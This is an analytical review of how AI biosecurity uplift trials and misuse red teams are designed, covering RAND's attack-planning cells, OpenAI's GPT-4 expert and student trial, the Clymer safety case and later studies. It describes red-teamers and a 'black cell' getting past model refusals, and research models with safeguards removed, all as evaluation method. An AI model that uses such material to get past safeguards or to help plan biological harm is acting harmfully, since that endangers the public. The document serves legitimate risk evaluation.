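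*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how such teams prepare. They set out the goals, resources and usual methods of the opponent, which can be a named group or a general type of attacker. They then agree rules of engagement with the client, covering the scope of the test, the kind of attacker, what is off limits and who is legally protected. To imitate a poorly funded criminal gang, for example, the rules might allow the team two weeks, an ordinary employee's account and free software, and forbid any technique the gang has never used.

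AI red teams seem to do much less of this. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team would normally settle these matters. They recommend that AI red teams define the attacker as specifically as possible, keep to that definition, and update their attacker profiles as new intelligence comes in. This would help even a developer that goes on to use experts, because a team that has to write down whether its attacker is a trained biologist or a hacker with no biology will at least notice if its recruits don't match that description.

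Organisers can easily enforce some of the limits. They can withhold software, restrict accounts, cap spending and end the exercise on time, and they can search the logs afterwards for forbidden techniques. But they can't stop a professional from knowing where to look. If an experienced intruder and a beginner use the same free tool for the same eight hours, it may return the same hundred results to both. The intruder quickly sees which three are worth pursuing, while the beginner may spend the whole day on the other 97. No rule can make the intruder repeat that mistake sincerely, because the intruder already knows those results aren't worth pursuing.

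Livermore's ban on classified material kept Dobson and Selden ignorant of bomb design only because they had never learned it. The laboratory's own designers would still have known how to design a bomb under the same ban.

Organisers might try to compensate for expertise by giving specialists less time than a beginner would have. To set the right limit, they would need to know how much faster specialists are, and Hinds found that experts estimate this poorly. Even an accurate average wouldn't fix the problem, because a specialist who runs out of time may have been an hour from finishing, while a beginner who is stuck on a step may still be stuck after six months.

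Restricting a team to its opponent's known techniques causes a different problem in uplift studies, because the opponent used those techniques before it had the new model. If the model's main effect is to let a gang do something it couldn't do before, the restriction excludes what the developer wants to measure. The organisers could allow any technique the model suggests, but an expert can steer the model towards a suggestion with a well-chosen question, so the expert's knowledge would still influence the result.

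These problems matter less to a security firm, whose client usually wants to know whether its defences would stop or detect a certain gang using the gang's usual methods. The test is still useful, if slightly harsh, when the tester carries out those methods more competently than the gang would. Uplift, however, depends on whether the gang could learn to do something new, and the tester's competence makes that harder to find out.

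In an uplift study, organisers can still use rules to give the group with the model and the control group the same hours, budget and software. Organisers who want to remove an expert's judgement as well have to choose different people, as RAND did when it built attack-planning cells from people of different backgrounds.

### Treating the expert result as a worst case

A developer can instead let experts do their best and treat the result as an upper limit on what weaker attackers could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works this out in detail for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns an AI assistant that could help with serious harm if it answered every request, but has safeguards to stop it. The developer has to show that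 the safeguards keep the added risk below some threshold.

Clymer and colleagues define the attacker in this argument, a "novice", as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field of risk and less than $30,000 to spend. A serious attempt means more than two weeks' work. The red team testing the safeguards is much better prepared. The developer hires contractors for their record of getting past such safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops the weakest performers. It also runs a public competition. Everyone on the red team has at least the information, money and access that a novice would have, and none of them owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

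Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to them despite the safeguards. The developer records how long this takes. Red-teamers can take the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, whereas a real attacker would need particular answers at particular stages. If well-paid expert red-teamers need 200 hours to get a given number of answers, a typical novice should need at least 200.

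Letting experts use their full skill to test safeguards is conservative because the likely errors all make the assistant look more dangerous than it is. If the red team is far more skilled than any real attacker, the developer will underestimate how long the safeguards would delay one, and may spend more on them than it needed to. The expertise that spoils an uplift trial is an advantage here, so there is no reason to ask experts to act as if they knew less.

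The argument is weaker for attackers with expertise in a single field. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone inexperienced in the field of risk, such as biology. A professional hacker who has never worked in a laboratory fits that definition but could be as good as the contractors at getting past safeguards. The safety case requires red-teamers to be more competent than novices on average, so some novices could still be better than the whole team. To get a limit that covers such an attacker, the developer would have to recruit people at least as good as the hacker at getting past safeguards.

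A small red team may also miss a weakness that one of many thousands of users later finds and shares. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by continuing the tests after release and having the developer respond within a month of seeing the risk rise. In one of their simulations, the risk crosses the threshold about three months after the safeguards suddenly stop working, though that delay depends on the numbers they chose for the example. They warn that the approach would not suit an attack that takes only a few days.

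### Why the worst case does not measure uplift

A red-teamer may already know the correct answer to a harmful request, perhaps from an earlier round. Clymer and colleagues discuss one way to handle this, which is to tell all the red-teamers the answers in advance and see whether they can still get them from the assistant. This makes the red team's job easier, so the test of the safeguards becomes more conservative. Giving participants the answers would ruin an uplift trial, because they would have nothing left to learn from the model.

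The same difference appears in how Clymer and colleagues calculate risk. They define the added risk, *U*, as a difference:

*U* = *R*(assistant with safeguards) − *R*(no assistant)

Each *R* is the expected harm in a year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the chance of success averaged over attackers who persist for different lengths of time.

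The red team's results affect only the first *R*. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker facing safeguards makes the same progress as one without them, only later. If an attacker with an unprotected assistant would reach some chance of success after 20 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 15, an attacker with the protected assistant would reach the same chance after 35. The 15-day delay is estimated from the red team's results. If the red team works faster than a novice would, the estimated delay is too short and the first *R* is too high, so *U* is also too high, which is an error on the safe side.

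The red team never attempts the attack without the assistant, so in this safety case specialists in the threat estimate the second *R*, a novice's chance of success without the assistant. The developer subtracts this figure, so unlike the first *R*, it should err on the low side. An estimate that is too high makes the assistant look safer. The curse of knowledge tends to push the estimate up, because experts credit beginners with knowledge they don't have. Measuring how well specialists do without the assistant would be worse still, because it would give an upper limit on what novices can do, and the calculation needs a lower limit.

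For example, suppose novices have a 1 percent chance of success without an assistant, and the red team's results imply a chance of at most 4 percent with the protected assistant. The assistant then adds at most 3 percentage points. If the specialists overrate novices and estimate their unassisted chance at 3 percent, the calculated maximum increase is only 1 point. A developer with a threshold of 2 points would release the model and believe it had been cautious.

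Clymer and colleagues do say that the specialists should estimate conservatively, which for this figure means erring low. The developer could go further and set the figure to zero. It would then attribute the whole 4 percent to the assistant and could not understate the increase by overrating novices. But it would also attribute to the assistant attacks that would have succeeded anyway, and if that risk is already large, almost no model could pass. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar concern, warning that evaluations which are too conservative may end up "crying wolf".

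Before working out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, the developer needs a second, equally important estimate of what a novice could do with the assistant unprotected. Specialists make this estimate too, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. If those tests measured uplift only on experts, the estimate for novices could be far too low, as in the earlier worked example. Even a red team that is very good at testing the safeguards won't catch that mistake, because its job is only to measure the delay.

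## RAND's attack-planning teams with different kinds of expertise

Rules can't remove a specialist's knowledge, but an organiser can choose people with different expertise. RAND did this in 2023, when it had 15 teams of three plan a biological attack on paper. Twelve teams had a mix of relevant skills, and three lacked some of them. RAND wanted to know whether the language models of the day led to better plans than the internet alone. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported no significant difference.

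This finding is out of date as evidence about AI models. RAND tested two unnamed models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on. About a year later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. The experiment's method is still worth studying because it varied what the teams knew as well as whether they had a model.

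### The twelve standard teams

RAND supplied 27 of the 45 participants, and the other 18 came from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that also helped design the study. RAND suggested that each of the twelve standard teams, which it called red cells, include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one person experienced with language models.

The teams played attackers in four scenarios: a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group publicising its cause, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the ground for a conventional war. Each scenario specified the attacker's aims, location, targets and resources. Three standard teams worked on each scenario. RAND randomly assigned one team internet access only and the other two internet access plus a model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B".

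The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Every team received a two-page introduction to AI assistants, which included advice on getting around refusals. RAND barred all the teams from using the dark web, printed material and sources in other languages.

RAND did not try to fill the teams with bioterrorism specialists. Mouton and colleagues accepted that specialists might be better at thinking like an attacker, but they wanted to find out whether a model could supply that knowledge. This choice is sensible in an uplift study, although a team that followed the suggested mix already had some expertise in biology, operational planning and elicitation.

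### How the adjudicators scored the plans

Four biologists rated the plans' biological feasibility and four security experts rated their operational feasibility. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 meant catastrophic flaws, 5 meant several modest flaws and 9 meant no flaws. They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the person who had given the lowest score explained why, then the person who had given the highest did the same, and the others added anything they had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score.

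Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score, using the geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan rated 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0. A plan rated 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average, but its viability is only about 2.2. The formula ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the two ratings would, so a serious weakness in one field greatly lowers a plan's viability, which is appropriate for an attack that needs both fields.

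In scenario 3, the standard team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37. The adjudicators found its biology thin, and confusing or wrong where it was detailed. The team may have neglected the biology to work on operations. Evidently, a team can have a large gap in one field even when the organisers meant the team to cover that field.

### No significant difference between the standard teams

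The twelve standard teams received these viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 below the four without one. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored 7 or higher, the range RAND called satisfactory.

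The result doesn't settle whether the models helped or hurt, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would be most of the difference between a plan with "several modest flaws" and one with "only minor flaws". Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of significance might be due to the small sample, but still concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' capabilities, partly because they found no meaningful help in the chat logs.

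Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND and OpenAI, which ran its own trial in the same period, may both have overstated their results. He pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. In RAND's trial, however, the plans made with models scored lower, so a significant result would have meant that the models made the plans worse.

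The control group had only four teams, so one unusual team could change the result. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored lowest of the four. Without it, the control average rises to 3.70 and the models' deficit nearly doubles, to 0.40.

Safeguards also limited how much the models helped the teams. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B gave more information, but in small pieces that users had to check. RAND didn't test a helpful-only model, so the trial can't separate what information the models contained from what the teams managed to get out of them.

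Participants' impressions were a poor indication of how good their plans were. In scenario 1, the team with LLM B said it had obtained the information it needed, and then produced the worst plan of the twelve. This is only one team, but it is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask users how much a model helped them.

### Three teams with expertise left out

RAND ran three more teams on scenario 3, each lacking some of the standard teams' expertise. Two of them, called "crimson cells", had members with relevant operational experience but little experience of biology or language models. The crimson cell using LLM A scored 2.12 and the one using LLM B scored 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all 15 teams. The standard teams using the same models in the same scenario scored 2.37 and 3.24, respectively.

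RAND added the third team, the "black cell", after noticing that the standard teams were struggling to get useful help from the models. Its members were very experienced with language models and good at getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Their plan scored 5.50 for biology and 5.00 for operations.

After RAND examined the chat logs and talked with the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the members' skill at getting past refusals had made no difference. They attributed the biology score mainly to diligent reading and good interpretation of the academic literature, rather than to expert knowledge that skilled users had drawn out of the model. The central tactics of the plan didn't come from the model either.

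If RAND is right, the best plan came from the black cell, whose members had no experience in either of the main fields and did most of the work without the AI. They look like novices by the strict definition used here, but all 45 participants were researchers, and the black cell was clearly good at reading scientific papers. Like Livermore's physicists, its members lacked subject knowledge but had research ability, whereas many real amateurs would lack both.

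The black cell's first place is also less certain than its score suggests. Because the team started and finished later than the others, only four experts scored its plan, two in each field, and their scores didn't go through formal adjudication. Adjudication had lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.5 from the black cell's score leaves 4.74, below the 5.11 that a standard team achieved in scenario 2. However, the adjudicators considered scenario 2 the easiest biologically and scenario 3 one of the harder ones. The next-best plan in scenario 3 scored 3.57, so adjudication would have had to lower the black cell's score by about 1.7 points to match it.

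A commenter in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the black cell's result basically an anecdote because it came from one team. The commenter suggested that people who are good at getting around a model's safeguards may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm, or that the score was just noise, but one team's result is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

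The crimson cells may have done badly because they didn't know biology, because they didn't know how to use the models, or both. Familiarity with AI can matter a great deal. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete beginner who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. To isolate the effect of not knowing biology, RAND would have needed similar teams that knew how to use a model.

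Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to be a greater source of variation than access to a model. Walsh likewise wrote that "it probably matters more who is on the team". The scores support this fairly well, since the stripped teams alone ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, although three teams is a very small sample. But the conclusion is about how good the plans were, so it doesn't establish which kind of team gained most from having a model.

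### The comparison RAND did not make

The three crimson and black cells, which lacked some of the relevant expertise, all had access to a language model. RAND had no comparison crimson or black cell that used only the internet, so it did not measure how much the model helped these teams.

For example, the two crimson cells averaged 1.69. If similar teams without a model would have averaged 1.2, the models raised their scores by about half a point. If similar teams would have averaged 2.2, the models lowered their scores by about the same amount. Mouton and colleagues noted that the results did not show how much worse the crimson cells might have done without their models. The low scores show that the models didn't make these people competent, but not that the models failed to help them.

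No plan can score below 1, so the crimson cell that scored 1.25 can't have gained more than 0.25 from LLM B, and the one that scored 2.12 can't have gained more than 1.12 from LLM A. Measured this way, the help was small for the first team and at most moderate for the second. But the scale can miss early progress. A team that goes from no idea to half a plan may still have a catastrophic flaw and score 1, even though it is much closer to a workable plan.

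We can learn almost nothing about the black cell from the same reasoning, because up to 4.24 of its 5.24 points could in principle have come from the model. The only evidence that the real figure was close to zero comes from the chat logs and the team's own account, and we can't tell from either what the team would have written without the model. For instance, the model might have suggested useful reading early on, and the team's members might have remembered the reading but not the suggestion.

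### Whether the players knew too much or too little

The standard teams were meant to include a biologist and a strategist, so they could have hidden a danger by knowing too much. Mouton and colleagues raised the opposite worry, that their players may have "lacked the requisite expertise and knowledge" to imitate real attackers. In that case, the trial could have found no difference even if the models were dangerous, because the players couldn't use good advice.

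The scores give some help in choosing between these. RAND's standard teams averaged 3.52 out of 9 without a model, so they had plenty of room to improve, unlike the panel in the earlier worked example. Their expertise could still have hidden some uplift if the models of 2023 knew only things the teams already knew.

The low scores fit RAND's worry better, but they would fit just as well if planning such an attack were hard for anyone. Mouton and colleagues noted that the Global Terrorism Database lists only 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 attacks over 50 years. The median death toll of those 36 attacks was zero.

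Paskov and colleagues, who include Guest from the RAND study, write that researchers have to use students, professionals or domain experts in place of real attackers, whose motives and constraints are different. Researchers can still vary the expertise of these stand-ins. RAND could have run some teams with bioterrorism specialists and some with no biologist, each with and without a model. If the teams without a biologist gained more from the model, the standard teams would have understated the danger from less knowledgeable attackers, whereas a larger gain for the specialists would justify RAND's worry about its players.

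### How many teams the comparison would take

RAND's scores allow a rough estimate of the number of teams needed, starting with the simpler task of measuring uplift for one kind of team. The twelve standard scores have a standard deviation of about 0.86. If *n* teams have a model and *n* do not, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

SE = 0.86 × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*) = 0.86 × √(2/*n*)

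Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, meaning a four in five chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose the organisers want to detect an uplift of one point. Then:

1 = 2.8 × 0.86 × √(2/*n*)

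*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 0.86)² ≈ 11.6

They need twelve teams with a model and twelve without, or 24 in all.

RAND had eight teams in one arm and four in the other. The standard error of the difference between them was about 0.53, so the trial had 80 percent power only for effects of about 1.5 points or more. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0. An observed difference of roughly that size would just have reached significance, but the trial would have missed a true effect that large about half the time. They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Twenty times is closer, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, and 80 percent power would take about 240 teams in each arm, though few people would care about a difference that small.

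Comparing the uplift of two kinds of team takes more. The organisers now need four groups, namely standard teams with and without a model and stripped teams with and without one. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

(stripped with model − stripped without) − (standard with model − standard without)

With *m* teams in each group, all four averages add to the uncertainty:

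SE = 0.86 × √(4/*m*)

To detect a one-point difference in uplift with 80 percent power:

*m* = 4 × (2.8 × 0.86)² ≈ 23.2

That means 24 teams in each of the four groups, or about 95 in total. This is four times as many as the simpler trial needed to detect an effect of the same size. If stripped teams gained only half a point more than standard teams, the number would roughly quadruple again, to more than 370.

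These figures are approximate, mostly because twelve scores are too few to estimate the spread well. The true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 0.6, in which case the four-group trial would need about 50 teams, or as high as 1.5, in which case it would need about 270. Stripped teams might also vary more than standard ones, as RAND's three did. But some of the spread came from using scenarios of unequal difficulty. Within each scenario, the standard deviation was about 0.72. If all the teams had worked on the same scenario, 17 in each group might have been enough, though the result would apply only to that scenario.

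Mouton and colleagues suggested other ways to reduce the noise, such as matching the teams' skills more closely and giving everyone the same background information. Sharing background information would need care in a study of missing expertise, because a briefing on the biology could give a team the knowledge that the organisers had deliberately left out.

### Larger trials, narrower participants

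With three people per team and up to 80 hours per person, 95 teams could use nearly 23,000 hours of work, compared with at most 3,600 for RAND's 15 teams. One way to save time is to shorten the exercise, as Meta did in the trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where two-person teams had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Meta also calculated beforehand how many participants it would need, and it found no significant uplift. But a six-hour limit may change which teams do well. RAND credited the black cell's success to careful reading over several weeks, and six hours leaves little time for that.

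Trials have nonetheless grown. The studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, which covered other subjects as well as biology, had a median of 110 participants. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights collected attack plans from 527 non-experts, with between 120 and 140 in each of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. A big company could therefore run a trial large enough to compare two levels of expertise.

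Gupta and colleagues instead recruited from a single band of expertise, with a minimum and a maximum. For the biological plans, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a biology degree. Only the nuclear domain had no minimum. They excluded people with no training because they could not turn a model's instructions into action. They excluded more skilled people partly because they could already plan attacks, and including them would confuse existing ability with the model's help, "inflating the measured effect".

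That last argument is doubtful for a trial with a control group. If skilled people are equally common in both groups, their existing ability raises both averages equally and cancels out. If the model substitutes for expertise, including skilled people would lower the measured uplift. The argument about untrained people is more plausible, but it is a prediction about uplift that a trial could have tested. Gupta and colleagues also assigned people to domains they had studied, so the trial couldn't show how much the model would help someone with good training in the wrong field.

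Developers still run small trials. In one, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using a new model called Beam and others using a rival model, Kimi K3. According to the report, the result was not statistically significant, and the small sample included a large outlier. Beam's developers nonetheless concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison of two models can't establish that, because both might help. Very low scores with both models would be better evidence, because they would limit how much either model could have helped, just as the crimson cells' low scores limit how much they can have gained.

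Two recent recommendations would make such results easier to judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks developers to make clear what an uplift experiment had enough power to detect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise. Doing both would be expensive. If scores varied as much as RAND's did, a developer would need 24 teams for each kind of user to detect a one-point uplift. Even then, it could reliably detect a difference in uplift between two kinds of user only if that difference was about 1.4 points or more.

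## OpenAI's trial with experts and students

In the same month that RAND reported its results, OpenAI published the first large trial in which each of two levels of expertise had its own control group, which RAND's stripped teams had lacked. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 "student-level" participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. This made four groups of 25. (Gupta and colleagues cite the trial as an example of testing without control groups or randomisation, but it had both.)

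The students were not novices in the strict sense used here. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. Still, the experts seemed to gain more from the model than the students did. If that pattern were real and general, testing on experts would overstate how much the model helps weaker attackers.

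### Five tasks and five measures

Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that had also worked on RAND's study, wrote five research tasks on creating a biological threat, from the first idea to its release. Each participant worked alone on all five, in random order, during a session of up to five hours. The tasks concerned different agents and processes, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon.

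OpenAI measured five outcomes. Experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation (whether the participant found new approaches). The experts didn't know whether the participant had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants to rate its difficulty from 1 to 10.

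The model raised the experts' mean accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI warned that some of this increase could reflect writing style, since models produce long, detailed answers and people searching the web may leave out details they find. Innovation scores were low in every group. The model didn't save time or make the tasks seem easier.

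### The argument over the significance test

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences were statistically significant. The lack of significance depended on how OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. It compared the groups on every measure, for every task and in both cohorts, which could make as many as 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would be expected to make two or three of those "significant". OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and would lower it to 0.001 for 50 comparisons.

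OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. It didn't specify which cohort it meant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. Researchers use it to guard against testing many possible effects and reporting whichever one stands out by chance. But OpenAI had an obvious question before it started, which was whether the model made people more accurate, and one test would have answered it. Marcus was right, at least about accuracy. Walsh also noted that the correction had determined the result.

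Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few unusually good biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. Marcus also noted that on one of the later tasks, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 for accuracy, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five high scores had been distributed at random among the 50 experts, at least four would have been in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

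OpenAI itself had doubts about relying on statistical significance. Standard tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but missing a real effect may be much worse when a capability is dangerous. OpenAI also didn't know how large a gain would be worrying. Gupta and colleagues later required a gain of at least a tenth of a measure's range, as well as statistical significance. On a scale from 1 to 10 that is 0.9, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short.

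In OpenAI's trial, the unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little, and the trial was too small to show much about the students. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk, which is true of OpenAI's trial but misleading.

### Whether the experts really gained more

The experts' accuracy improved about three and a half times as much as the students'. We would expect this if the model complemented expertise, and Marcus interpreted the results in roughly this way. He thought few of the non-experts got "over the hump", while the experts benefited at every stage.

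The difference between the two gains is 0.63 points, and the trial was far too small to establish a difference of that size. The footnote gives some idea of how noisy the scores were. If it refers to the experts, then for 0.88 to be significant with 25 people in each group, the standard deviation of their average accuracy scores must have been below about 1.9. Suppose it was 1.5 in all four groups. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is then:

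SE = 1.5 × √(4/25) = 0.6

The observed difference is barely larger than its standard error. If both cohorts gained the same amount, chance would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 29 percent of the time. With this much noise, a trial would need nearly 180 people in each group, or more than 700 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.63.

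One unusual person could also have changed the students' result. If one student in the model group had averaged 10 for accuracy instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.36, more than the students' whole gain. In the 20-person trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one outlier accounted for about 85 percent of their group's combined score.

### The two cohorts used different models

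Even a much larger trial with this design couldn't have shown that expertise caused the difference, because the experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. For security reasons, OpenAI gave the research version only to the experts, and it took their phones and monitored them in person at a secure site.

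OpenAI noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. They may have missed information they needed, but they had enough time, since the median student finished in a little over three hours. A keyword search found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. A classifier built on GPT-4 found a smaller gap, with refusals or technical errors affecting 28 of the students' responses and 17 of the experts'.

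As a crude estimate of how much the refusals mattered, suppose they removed all the model's help in 10 percent of the students' conversations and had no effect on the rest. Without refusals, the students' gain would then have been 0.25 / 0.9, or about 0.28, still far below 0.88. But the refusals could have had a much larger effect, because they were probably concentrated on the most important questions, and students who expected a refusal may not have asked some questions at all.

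The two versions also answered differently when neither refused. The research version wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures and cited web addresses, some of them invented. These differences could have raised the experts' completeness scores regardless of what the experts knew.

Other differences between the cohorts also complicate the comparison. About half of the students used language models every day, while very few experts did. This should have helped the students, although OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy. It could also have made students in the internet-only group more likely to use AI tools during the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools against the rules, and OpenAI supervised the students less closely than the experts. If a few students in the internet-only group did this,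 the trial would have understated how much GPT-4 helped the other students.

### Room to improve, and how the scoring used it

The experts had plenty of room to improve. On every task except the first, very few people in either cohort scored 9 or 10 for accuracy. This isn't surprising, since a PhD biologist specializes in one area of biology and the tasks covered several. Unlike the fully covered panel in the earlier worked example, these experts worked separately and had gaps in their knowledge that a model could fill.

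The students probably had more room still, but the scoring may have hidden some of their progress. As Walsh explained, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps, even if they were right. Consider a task with two steps, where a model raises everyone's chance of getting the second step right by 40 percentage points and doesn't affect the first. Experts get the first step right 90 percent of the time and students 30 percent. If each step is worth one mark, the average gains are:

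experts: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

students: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

The experts gain three times as much, although the model taught both groups the same thing. If the two steps earned marks separately, both groups would gain 0.4. Under OpenAI's rule, then, a larger gain for experts doesn't show that they learned more from the model. The rule is still reasonable, since a real attacker who gets an early step wrong is also likely to fail.

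There is a little direct evidence that experts use models better. OpenAI read a small sample of the conversations and found that the experts had asked more detailed questions. A commenter on *GPT-4o System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described testing models for biosecurity both while pretending to know less biology and while using everything they knew, and said the second approach always drew out the most dangerous answers. This is one person's experience, and getting dangerous answers from a model isn't the same as uplift, because the expert may already have known much of what the model said.

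The students' results also hint at the opposite pattern. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it, as one would expect if the model had supplied some of the expertise they lacked. But the students' average gain was small, so they may already have been close to the experts on those tasks.

### Both cohorts were biologists

OpenAI compared deep and shallow training in a single field, but didn't test people skilled in one field who need help with another. A professional hacker asking about biology may know less than these students but be more persistent and better at research, and the results for the two cohorts are no basis for predicting how much such a person would gain. Experts could also gain more than students within biology and still gain the most in fields outside it.

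To avoid creating a complete weapon plan, the trial used five unrelated tasks, which also removed much of the work of combining fields. Nobody had to make one stage fit the next or notice that a choice in the laboratory would cause a problem with transport. An attacker with a gap in their expertise might need the most help with that work.

### Later trials and later models

OpenAI soon fixed the problem of the two models. For its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published that August, it randomly assigned both experts and "novices" to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version without refusals. This design can separate the effects of expertise and refusals. But OpenAI put the pass rates in a chart and didn't discuss which group had gained more. It rated the biological risk as low. According to the LessWrong post, the chart showed that the model clearly helped people, and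 the novices scored puzzlingly close to the experts.

Meta also tested pairs at two skill levels for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The null result is little help in judging which level gains more.

The finding that a model provides "at most a mild uplift" is now obsolete. OpenAI later reported that o1, without its safety measures or a human user, was more accurate than an expert baseline 75 percent of the time on similar long-form questions. Six biology experts who used o1 for a week all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rejects the long-form questions that OpenAI developed with Gryphon as a main indicator of risk, because models now do too well on them.

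Questions that a model can answer by itself are also a poor way to compare users. A student and a professor who both copy the model's answer will get the same score, and the student will appear to have gained more only because the student started lower. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The students' gain of 0.25 points in OpenAI's trial therefore does not show how much current models help beginners with written biology tasks.

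## Novices in biology trials, on paper and in the laboratory

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that AI gave novices large gains on written biology tasks. The same month, another group reported that novices in a laboratory were no more likely to finish a series of tasks with AI than without it. The two trials used many of the same mid-2025 models, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks and the participants than with the models. Neither trial used "novice" in the strict sense.

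### Written tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, tested people on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology worked on six sets of multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding and design tasks. Each usually did one task, either with or without the models.

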